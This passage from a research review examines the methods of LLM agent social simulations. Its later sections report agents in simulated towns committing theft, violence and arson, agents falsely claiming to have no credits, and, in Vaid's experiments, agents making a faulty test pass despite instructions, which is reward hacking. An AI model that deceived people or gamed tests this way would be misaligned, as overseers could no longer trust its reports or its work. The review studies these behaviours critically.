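| Memory: agents carry something over from earlier rounds | each agent acts only once | 83.5% |
| Minimal control: the prompt does not prescribe the behaviour under study | the prompt tells agents to show confirmation bias | 46.7% |
| Unawareness: models cannot work out what the study is about | the prompt sets out a famous experiment | 37.7% |
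| Realism: researchers compare the results with data on people | they compare them only with a mathematical model | 36.1% |

Only 14 studies met all six requirements, and 91.1% clearly failed at least one. The rates for each requirement are more informative, because a study can easily fail one of six and some are stricter than others. For example, a study met the profile requirement even if it gave its agents only a role.

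Whether a prompt controls too much depends on the research question. Telling most agents to be selfish would spoil a study of how people in general contribute to a public good, but not a study of how selfish people contribute to one.

To test unawareness, Zhou and colleagues showed each study's prompts to six models released in 2026 and asked them to name the experiment and the phenomenon. The models identified the purpose correctly in 65.2% of cases. The rate was 84% for games and social dilemmas, but only 25% for open-ended societies with no single phenomenon to find. In 50.6% of cases, the same models judged that the prompts steered agents towards the result.

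An earlier pilot on 39 papers, using older models, found a recognition rate of 50.8%. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the problem grows as models improve. This is plausible, but the two rates come from different sets of papers, which could account for part of the rise.

### Fake news

*From Skepticism to Acceptance* (2024) reported that the spread of false stories among language-model agents depended on the topic and the agents' traits, much as it does in the real world. Its prompt said that people often exhibit confirmation bias and that the agents should do the same.

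Zhou and colleagues deleted only that instruction. In each run, 30 GPT-3.5 agents discussed a false story for 20 rounds, with three runs for each of six stories. At the end, 33% of agents believed the story, compared with 56% when the instruction was included. The gap was still 16 percentage points when the researchers reworded the rest of the prompt.

One instruction therefore accounted for a good part of the story's spread, though a third of the agents believed the story without it. Agents given the instruction repeated it in their reasoning and then endorsed the story, although it arguably should have made doubters harder to persuade. The rerun measured only how many agents believed the story, so it did not test whether the original findings about topics and traits hold without the instruction.

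### Friends and enemies

According to Fritz Heider's balance theory and a later extension, three people tend to become mutual friends, two friends with a common enemy, or mutual enemies. Cisneros-Velarde reported in 2024 that language-model agents also reached these balanced states, and called this remarkable because nothing guaranteed it. Each agent received a prompt listing its opinions of the other two and the opinion one of them held of the other, and then had to answer whether its new opinion would be positive or negative.

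In the rerun, the agents had personalities, talked to each other and described their opinions in their own words, which software then scored as positive or negative. Each agent had to infer from the conversation how the other two got on. The share of balanced states fell from 60.7% to 34.4%, with 640 runs of Llama 3 in each condition.

A 34.4% rate of balance is not obviously low, although Zhou and colleagues say that balance vanished. Each of the three agents can like or dislike each of the other two, which gives 2⁶ = 64 possible patterns, and only five are balanced. Random opinions would produce balance about 8% of the time. The higher rate in the rerun may come from ordinary friendliness, since the agents tried to preserve their friendships and three mutual friends count as balanced.

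The redesign also withheld information that agents need in order to seek balance. An agent can't side with a friend against an enemy if it doesn't know who dislikes whom. But this is only part of the explanation, because agents often noticed that two of their friends were enemies and stayed friends with both.

### The telephone game

In the telephone game, each player passes a message on to the next. *Exploring Prosocial Irrationality for LLM Agents* (2025) used it among other tests and reported that its agents were highly consistent with people in some kinds of irrational behaviour. In the game, the agents were prompted to pass on each message "as accurately as possible".

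Zhou and colleagues removed those words and ran 100 chains of 15 GPT-3.5 agents. The messages drifted from the original faster, losing about 0.011 more similarity per step on a scale with a maximum of 1. A third set of chains, whose agents were told to be as inaccurate as possible, did not differ significantly from the chains without an instruction (p = 0.079), which is weak evidence that the two behaved alike.

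The deleted words affected the result, but they are also part of the task, because people passing on a message usually try to get it right. Deleting them may even have made the agents more like people, whose messages also become distorted as they are passed along.

### Following the herd

Cho, Guntuku and Ungar (2025) studied whether an agent abandons its answer to a multiple-choice question when other agents disagree. Their prompt listed the other agents' answers. In the rerun, GPT-4o mini instead discussed the question with agents that favoured a particular answer, and had to infer their views from what they said.

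Across 2,152 questions, the odds that an agent switched to the others' answer were 1.54 times as high in the original design, where agents read a list, as they were after a discussion. For example, if 30% of agents switched after a discussion, about 40% would switch after reading a list. Agents still herded after a discussion, but less often.

The agents may have switched less in conversation because they were less sure what the others thought, since a conversation may not show the size of the majority as clearly as a list does. Zhou and colleagues object that the list resembles classical conformity experiments, but that resemblance helps researchers who want to compare agents with the people in those experiments.

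### A result that survived

De Marzo, Pietronero and Garcia (2023) added agents to a social network one at a time. Each newcomer saw how many friends the existing members had and chose whom to befriend. This produced a broad degree distribution, in which most agents had few friends and a few had very many. When such a distribution follows a power law, the number of agents with k friends is proportional to k^(−α). If α is 2, there are a quarter as many agents with 40 friends as with 20.

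Zhou and colleagues hid the friend counts. Each newcomer chatted with every existing member, wrote a one-sentence impression of each and used these impressions to choose friends. With the original 2,500 agents, this would take more than 3 million conversations, so they used 300 agents and did five runs, each with 44,850 conversations.

The distribution remained broad without the hints. The exponent α was 1.90 in the original design and 2.13 in the new one, a difference well within the margin of error. The data were compatible with a power law in both designs, but with only 300 agents, other broad distributions might fit as well.

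The distribution of friendships persisted without the hints, but the usual explanation for it, preferential attachment, no longer applied. That explanation requires newcomers to favour members who already have many friends, and these newcomers could not see who did. They may instead have liked the same friendly personalities. This is another case of underdetermination, because two different ways of choosing friends can produce the same distribution.

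### How reliable is the audit?

Language models did much of the judging, and some of their judgements were better than others. Cohen's κ measures how far two judges agree beyond what chance would produce. When models screened abstracts for inclusion, they agreed with human reviewers on 97% of a sample, against 67.3% expected by chance, so

κ = (0.970 − 0.673) / (1 − 0.673) ≈ 0.91

The six models agreed only moderately with human judges on whether prompts steered the agents (mean κ = 0.49, range 0.24 to 0.61), and the human check covered just 33 simulations. The models also disagreed with each other, with GPT-5.6 Terra accepting 28% of the prompts and Gemini 3.7 Flash 73%. The models tended to count personality descriptions as steering when human judges did not, so the 50.6% figure for steering is probably too high.

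Many papers also left out some of their prompts. The published percentages imply that the models could judge about 475 of the 576 studies, and 222 of those met the requirement of minimal control. The true rate would be between 39%, if none of the other studies met it, and 56%, if all of them did. Zhou and colleagues call their rates upper bounds because they suspect that the missing prompts were worse than the published ones, but they can't check this.

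The recognition rate may overstate how often models recognise a social experiment without being asked, because the question itself suggested that the prompt might replicate one. The original studies often used older models, as did at least four of the reruns, and those models may have recognised fewer experiments. The test for the redesigned prompts was also easier than the one for the published prompts, since it only required that GPT-4o not guess the theory.

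The fake-news and telephone reruns are the most convincing, because they changed only an instruction. The other three also changed what agents knew and how they communicated. Zhou and colleagues chose all five from papers that had released complete code and broken at least one of the rules on control and awareness, so the results are weak evidence of how many of the 576 studies would fail. They also didn't compare any rerun's outcome with measurements of people, so the reruns show that published results can depend heavily on the prompt, but not which version is closer to human behaviour.

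### Changing the wording and the model

Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, tested whether the format of the prompt affects the result of a ten-round prisoner's dilemma with Axelrod's payoffs. They described the same payoff-maximising character in plain prose, in a bulleted list or in a table. Two copies of GPT-5.2 cooperated in 98.2% of moves with the prose description and in 23.0% with the list.

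They also varied how the prompt described the game and how it presented the record of earlier rounds. The table shows the largest difference in cooperation between any two versions, in percentage points. An asterisk marks differences that were not statistically significant.

| What varied | GPT-5.2 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Format of the character description | 75.2 | 77.7 | 36.0 | 7.7 |
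| Description of the game | 19.3 | 3.3 | 9.0* | 8.8 |
| Format of the game record | 6.2 | 2.7* | 13.8* | 1.0* |

A team that tested only DeepSeek would have concluded that the format hardly mattered.

Changing from prose to a list often affected cooperation more when a model played a copy of itself than when it played scripted opponents. GPT-5.2's cooperation shifted by 75 points against its copy, compared with an average of 27 against four scripted opponents, probably because each copy's defections provoked the other's. The effect was also larger against copies for Claude and Gemini, but smaller for DeepSeek. Testing one agent at a time is therefore not enough to show that a group result is robust.

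An earlier paper by the same team, *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026), proposes that researchers state their claim, decide in advance what to vary, and limit the claim to the conditions under which it held. A claim meant to guide policy would need more checks than one meant to suggest a hypothesis. The paper also separates changes that should affect the results from those that should not. In a simulated social network, agents interacted more with like-minded others when the network already linked more like-minded agents, which helps researchers define where the result applies. If the results change because prose was replaced with bullets, the method may be unreliable.

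These checks can themselves give inconsistent results. In the earlier paper, GPT-5.2's social network responded to the number of posts each agent saw but not to how often agents were active. In the later one, the reverse was true. The two papers may have compared different settings, but a single check evidently isn't enough to establish which settings matter.

### Adding a cause on purpose

Stable results can still have the wrong explanation. Liu and colleagues tested 23 behavioural rules in four simulated settings, adding one rule at a time, and found that 12 had a clear effect in the predicted direction.

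One setting was a public-goods game modelled on an experiment by Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter. Four players each receive 20 credits per period, and every credit a player contributes returns 0.4 to each of the four, so the contributor loses 0.6 while the group as a whole gains. Players can then pay to punish each other. In the human experiment, contributions stayed high when punishment was possible.

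The simulated players behaved differently. The share who contributed anything fell from 88.6% in the first three periods to 79.2% in the last three, and 52% of punishments hit players who had given at least the group average. Liu and colleagues then added a sentence saying that the player was willing to spend credits to make a point. Punishments rose from 6.7 to about 22 per run and average contributions rose by 1.45 credits, but the share who contributed fell by another 2.7 percentage points. Whether punishment increased cooperation therefore depends on which measure of cooperation a researcher uses.

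The added sentence would count as steering if the researchers had reported the extra punishment as emergent. But they used punishment as the intervention and measured its effect on contributions, which the sentence doesn't mention.

Liu and colleagues wrote 26 versions of each rule in this game. For the rule that players dislike earning less than others, half of the versions moved contributions in the opposite direction from the one predicted. A sentence about contributing what one expects from others raised the share of contributors by 12 points when placed at the end of the character description, but by only about 4 when placed near the beginning. A researcher who tested only one wording in one position could have reached almost any conclusion about some of these rules.

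Judging all five rules took many more runs than the few needed to find the most influential one. The full experiment covered 268 combinations of model and wording. Samples of 40 led to the same conclusions as the full experiment on all five rules only 80% of the time.

### Who sees what, and when

Social life also depends on things outside people's heads, such as voting rules, prices and the posts a platform chooses to show. In *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation*, Li and Tao (2026) argue that researchers often leave these to the prompt or the software's defaults. They want a simulation to specify separately who is in it, what each agent can see, who acts when, and how actions change the world. For instance, most people may not hear of a new regulation for weeks, but announcing it in the prompt informs every agent at once.

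Li and Tao report no experiments, but the simulation of neighbourhood segregation by Liu and colleagues supports their point. When households could choose any number of actions per period, they chatted and followed their routines, and decided to move in only one of six runs. When they had to choose a single action, they decided to move in all six. The limit on actions therefore strongly affected whether any household decided to move, even though it has nothing to do with how households feel about their neighbours.

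Wu and Xiao (2026), in *Predicting the Scale Limits of Social Mechanisms in Agent Societies*, measured what happens to gossip as a population grows. They treat the effect of any social mechanism as a sum over the routes by which information reaches a decision:

E(N) = Σ q(N) Δ(N) + interactions

N is the population size, q is the share of decisions that the information reaches, and Δ is how much the information changes each of those decisions.

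In the rule-based simulation, each victim of a selfish act told four others at random. As the population grew a hundredfold, the share of decisions informed by gossip fell from 75% to 1.3%. With a public record, the share of informed decisions stayed near 93%, and the effect on behaviour was about −0.48, or −0.52 per informed decision. At the same effect per informed decision, private gossip should have an effect of about −0.39 in the smallest population and −0.007 in the largest. Its effect did almost disappear in the simulation as the population grew, although the agents responded to gossip exactly as before.

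The same thing happened with language-model agents. In a group of 8, gossip led to ten sanctions, while in a group of 64 it reached none of the 945 decisions. Someone who saw only the group results might have concluded that agents in large groups are more forgiving.

The wording of the gossip mattered too. The stated size of the population made no detectable difference when agents read only how many participants had reported a partner, but it did when the prompt also gave the percentage. Wu and Xiao also found that one model's rate of giving to strangers rose from about 60% to 93% within days under the same model name. The direction of an effect was usually more stable than rates like this.

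### The case for language models as stand-ins

The best argument for using language models in place of people starts from their success at imitating individuals' answers. Li and Tao, who think this is not enough, cite work in which models given a demographic description reproduced people's survey answers and voting preferences. Wu and Xiao cite models that predicted the average results of survey experiments and reproduced patterns of trust between partners. The calibrated models from the section on rock-paper-scissors matched how much groups of people cooperate in a range of games. According to this argument, if models keep getting better at imitating individuals, groups of them will become realistic too. Researchers could then run experiments that would be too slow, costly or harmful with people, and rerun the same simulated society with one thing changed.

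Defenders can also fairly reply to the audit that a steering prompt is a fault of the study, not the model, and that researchers can delete it. Human participants also often guess what an experiment is about, and psychologists try to limit the effect rather than give up on experiments. Models recognising an experiment is a problem only if it changes what they do, and the audit did not measure that separately for most of its studies.

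The evidence is strongest for averages over many separate answers, and it does not automatically extend to groups. In the prisoner's dilemma, changing the format affected GPT-5.2 nearly three times as much when it played a copy of itself. In the public-goods game, the agents did not respond to punishment as humans do. Li and Tao add that even perfect copies of people would behave unrealistically in an unrealistic environment.

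A language model is therefore a reasonable stand-in for people when it has already matched them on closely related questions, the claim concerns the direction of an average effect, and that direction holds across models and wordings. For group behaviour, the environment also has to be right. Few of the audited studies come close to meeting these conditions, since only 36.1% compared their results with human data. Some of the others were studying societies of AI agents and did not need to.

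Liu and colleagues recommend a more limited use, in which simulations help researchers choose which explanations to test on people. This requires fewer human experiments than testing every idea, and the conclusions still depend on how people behave. But it can also rule out good ideas. The number of players who contributed in their own simulation would have been a reason not to test punishment, which kept contributions high in the human experiment.

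## Towns run by language-model agents

Some researchers put language-model agents in a simulated town and leave them to live there. In 2026 the company Emergence AI ran five such towns from the same starting conditions. One had no crime, while in another every agent died within about four days. It is hard to say what caused the difference.

### From two days to fifteen

In 2023 researchers at Stanford placed 25 agents in a virtual town called Smallville. Each agent recorded its experiences, scored them by importance and periodically drew broader conclusions from them. Shaastra's *How AI agents' societies evolve* (2026) reports that the agents made friends and asked each other out on dates. Nobody scripted the dates, but a researcher had suggested the Valentine's Day party that prompted them.

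Smallville ran for 48 hours. In 2024 the company Altera AI ran Project Sid, in which large populations of agents spent four hours in the video game Minecraft, took on specialised roles and spread a religion. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) describes Emergence AI's towns, which ran for 15 days with ten agents each.

### Rules, survival and crime

Each town had more than 40 locations, and the agents had more than 120 tools for actions such as walking, sending messages, writing blog posts, punching, stealing and setting fire to buildings. Some tools worked only in certain places. For example, agents could vote only at the town hall, where a proposal needed 70% support.

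Agents lost energy constantly and died if it reached zero. Recharging cost credits. Each agent started with three credits and could earn more by presenting its achievements to the others, who voted on who deserved a grant. Agents could also ask for credits or steal them.

The rules prohibited theft, violence, arson, deception and hoarding. But influence was one of the agents' four needs, and the prompt listed punching and intimidation among the ways to gain it before adding that physical violence was criminal.

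| Model running the agents | Alive at the end | Crimes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 683 |
| A mixture of all four | 3 | 352 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 (ended after about 4 days) | 183 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 (all dead within 7 days) | 2 |

The crime totals come from *EMERGENCE WORLD*, Emergence AI's own page about the experiment. They are best treated as approximate, because the paper's breakdown by agent adds up to only 237 crimes in the mixed town.

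The totals also depend on how long the agents lived. The Gemini town had nearly four times as many crimes as the Grok town, but both averaged about 46 a day. GPT-5-mini's agents committed few crimes but also failed to do what they needed to survive. In the mixed town, crime rose steeply and then levelled off. Akkil and colleagues suggest that the agents may have developed some restraint, but seven of the ten had died by then.

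Counting crimes also misses dishonesty. Akkil and colleagues checked agents' statements against the record of credits and found 18 cases in the Claude town where an agent that still had credits claimed to have none and begged for more. No other town had as many confirmed deceptions.

The Claude agents also cast 98% of their votes in favour of proposals, which Emergence AI interprets as rubber-stamping. The voting rule may partly explain this high approval rate. A proposal passed automatically once six agents besides its proposer had voted for it, and the 58 proposals received an average of 5.7 votes each. Agents that would have voted against a proposal may often have been too late to vote.

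### What made the towns different?

The four single-model towns differed only in the model, so the model is the obvious explanation for their different outcomes. Emergence AI says it ran each set-up several times and the overall pattern was consistent. But it published figures from only one run of each, and it says it is not making causal claims about the models. It also used cheaper models instead of each company's best, so the results can't be used to rank the companies.

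Every town had the same personas, tools and survival rule, so none of these can explain the differences alone, but they could matter in combination with the model. The prompt for Blackbox, an intelligence specialist, included the instruction to "take what you can", and the one for Anchor, a conflict mediator, included the instruction to use "physical confrontations". A model that follows its persona closely will start more fights than one that gives more weight to the prohibitions. The gap between the Grok and Claude towns might shrink with gentler personas, or without the line about gaining influence by punching. Part of the behaviour may therefore come from the prompt, as in the simulations of the previous section.

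The survival rule could also have widened the differences. An agent that manages its credits badly will die whether or not it is violent, and an agent that is about to die has more reason to steal.

The model cannot be the whole explanation, because the three Gemini agents in the mixed town committed very different numbers of crimes. Flora committed 114 and Mira 102, but Anchor, the one told to use physical confrontations, committed only three. Each persona ran on only one model in this town, so the results cannot separate the effects of persona, circumstances and chance.

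Emergence AI highlights that the Claude agents broke rules in the mixed town but not in their own, and suggests that they learned unsafe norms from their peers. A single agent, Kade, committed all three of their recorded violations, one threat and two thefts, against Flora, which had burned down Kade's home twice. Kade took 4,122 actions in the mixed town and 1,826 in the Claude town. At the same rate, it would have committed about 1.3 violations on average in the Claude town, and would have committed none about a quarter of the time by chance alone.

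Kade may not have learned anything from its peers, either. Nobody burned down its home in the Claude town, so it might have retaliated there too if someone had. Emergence AI could test this by having a scripted agent burn down Kade's home in an otherwise peaceful Claude town.

According to Live Science's *AI agents resorted to crime and self-destruction to survive*, the researchers think the models turned to crime because they had ample time to develop distinct personalities. This explanation does not fit the Grok town, where an agent threw the first punch within hours and five agents had broken the rules by the end of the first day.

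### How many runs would be enough?

The Gemini town's 683 crimes all come from one run, and they may not be independent. When one agent punches another, the victim may hit back and others may join in, so a single early punch can affect the total. Researchers comparing two models therefore have to treat each run of a town as one observation. With one run per model, they cannot tell how much two runs of the same model would differ.

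The number of runs needed depends on that variation. Let σ be the standard deviation of the crime total between runs of the same town, and δ the difference researchers want to detect. For an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level, each town needs roughly

n = 16 × (σ/δ)²

runs. The Gemini and mixed towns differed by 331 crimes. Emergence AI has not published σ, but if it were also 331, a comparison would need about 16 runs of each town. If σ were twice as large, it would need about 64. If σ were half as large, the formula gives four, though with so few runs a more exact calculation gives six.

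Fewer runs are enough when the outcomes are completely different. Suppose every Claude town survives and every Grok town dies out. If the model made no difference, a split this complete would occur by chance 10% of the time with three runs of each. With four of each, it would occur in 2 of 70 equally likely arrangements, or about 3% of the time. If "several" runs means at least four, Emergence AI may already have good evidence that the model affects survival.

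To find out whether the personas contribute to the gap between the models, researchers would have to run both models with the original personas and with neutral ones, then compare the two gaps. Detecting a change in the gap as large as the standard deviation between runs would take about 32 runs in each of the four conditions, twice as many per condition as detecting a difference of that size between two conditions.

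ThePrint reports that Emergence AI's website has advertised a second season with newer models. The second season would be much more informative than the first if the company published every run.

### Who decides what an agent posts?

Emergence AI knows what its prompts contained, but on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026, each agent has a human owner who can instruct it privately. Within days of the opening, agents there had founded a religion called Crustafarianism and published manifestos against humanity, which many observers took as a sign of emergent machine intelligence.

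In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) tried to measure how much of this activity humans had prompted. Moltbook agents normally wake on a schedule, every four hours or more, and decide whether to post. An owner can prompt a post at any time, which should make the timing less regular. Li therefore calculated the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) of the gaps between each agent's posts.

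Li classed 15.3% of the 9,838 agents with at least five posts as autonomous (scores below 0.5) and 54.8% as human-influenced (scores above 1). The rest were unclear. Li traced four of six viral episodes to accounts with signs of human involvement and none to a clearly autonomous agent.

The exact percentages are less reliable than the general finding. Suppose an agent wakes every four hours and posts with probability p each time, without human prompting. Its coefficient of variation is √(1 − p). An agent that posts half the times it wakes scores about 0.71 and counts as unclear, and only agents that post more than three quarters of the times they wake score below 0.5. The method may therefore miss many autonomous agents. Moltbook also shut down for 44 hours during the study. An agent that posted every four hours before and after the shutdown would score above 1 unless the calculation left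 out the gap.

Li used the shutdown as a check, because owners had to log their agents back in afterwards. Of the accounts that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. This suggests that accounts with irregular timing have attentive owners, but not that the owners dictated the posts. Signs of human involvement in the posts' content did not match the timing classes.

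An agent that posts at perfectly regular intervals may still be following its owner's plan. *When Agents Talk* (2026) describes how owners write files that set an agent's beliefs, personality and posting rules. In interviews for *Looking for Something Weird to Happen* (2026), users said they steered their agents with the material and constraints they supplied, and one wanted to use an agent as a "brand ambassador". Researchers can use timing to detect when an owner intervenes, but not what the owner wrote beforehand. To find out whether agents would invent a religion without being told to, researchers would need to control the owners' files and run many separate networks.

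### A controlled test of whether cheating spreads

Deepak Akkil of Emergence AI told Shaastra that an agent who receives a hug tends to hug others within the next hour, and that crime spreads the same way. The town's records alone cannot establish that one act causes another. Agents who meet at a party may all hug because of the party, and agents in a burning town may all steal because they are short of credits. To test for causation, researchers have to control which agents see the first act.

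Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied reward hacking, which means earning a passing score by exploiting flaws in how the work is graded, in 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code could not pass. The instructions prohibited special code to get around a test and required agents to report any task they could not complete. Agents that made the faulty test pass anyway counted as cheats.

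In many of the experiments, Vaid gave agents a prepared record of their teammates' work and changed one feature of it. In others, Vaid changed the messages in the team chat or what agents saw on an earlier problem. The results below are for gpt-5.6-luna, the model used in most of the experiments.

| What Vaid changed | Cheating without the change | Cheating with it |
|---|---|---|
| Added one accepted cheat to the record | 44% | 96% |
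| Added a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 96% | 68% |
| Added an honest agent's warning to the chat (cheat not labelled) | 64% | 21% |
| Showed an accepted cheat on an earlier problem, then an empty record | 32% | 70% |

This design supports causal claims because the experimenter decided what each agent saw and kept the model, the problems and the other instructions the same. Most conditions had 84 agents, six on each of 14 problems. Agents that worked from a prepared record could not influence each other, so each one provided separate evidence, unlike ten agents in one town. Vaid also fixed the sample size, main outcome and comparisons before each experiment, which ruled out picking the best-looking comparison afterwards.

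Only 7% of agents cheated when working alone, but 33% did in the first round of teamwork, before they had seen any teammate's work. Vaid traced the difference to a sentence in the team instructions, rather than to teamwork itself. The sentence said that code that passed the visible tests would be accepted. With it, 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated, while without it, only 4 of 68 team agents with an empty record did.

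An accepted cheat might spread because it seems permitted or because it shows agents how to cheat, and both seem to matter. The line about the audit reduced cheating without changing the code, which points to permission. But when Vaid removed the labels from the record, 74 of 84 agents still cheated, compared with 81 of 84 with them. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them still cheated.

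The evidence from larger networks is weaker. Vaid placed one cheat in each of 12 networks of 256 agents, where each agent could see the work of six neighbours. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the others. But Vaid did not assign most of these agents a cheating neighbour, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. For example, agents also cheated more after seeing honest neighbours fail. In a controlled comparison, cheating reached 12% after three rounds when honest agents posted warnings and 30% when they stayed silent. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated.

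Accepted cheats do not spread among all models. Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat in 84 cases and reported the faulty test every time. About 80% of the agents in the experiments ran on gpt-5.6-luna, and every task was a programming problem with a faulty test. The results are strong evidence that accepted cheats spread among some models in this kind of work, but they do not show how often this happens in ordinary use.

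### Claims about agents and claims about people

Vaid relates the results to research showing that people are more likely to break a rule when they see others break it with approval. But the experiments had no human participants, and Vaid notes that language models readily adopt solutions they see in their prompts. A model could therefore copy a cheat without responding to anything like social approval. Giving human programmers the same problems and records would show whether the labels affect them the same way.

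Akkil and colleagues are also mainly interested in AI agents, and want to know whether agents that behave well in short tests will still do so over weeks alongside other companies' models. A town can help answer that without resembling human society, as long as its prompts, tools and pressures resemble those of real deployments. Telling agents that punching colleagues raises their influence weakens that resemblance, because few companies would give a software agent such a prompt.

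Other projects do make claims about people. Simile, a company founded by the researchers behind Smallville, uses simulations to forecast how populations will respond to change. Li and Tao warn that believable agents can still make decisions in the wrong way. James He, co-founder of a similar company called Artificial Societies, told Shaastra that models learn from the internet, where people interact very differently than in real life. His company therefore tries to capture group trends instead of relying on agents' individual conversations. Researchers can test such forecasts against what people later do, but they can't test Emergence AI's towns in a comparable way because no human community lives under those rules.
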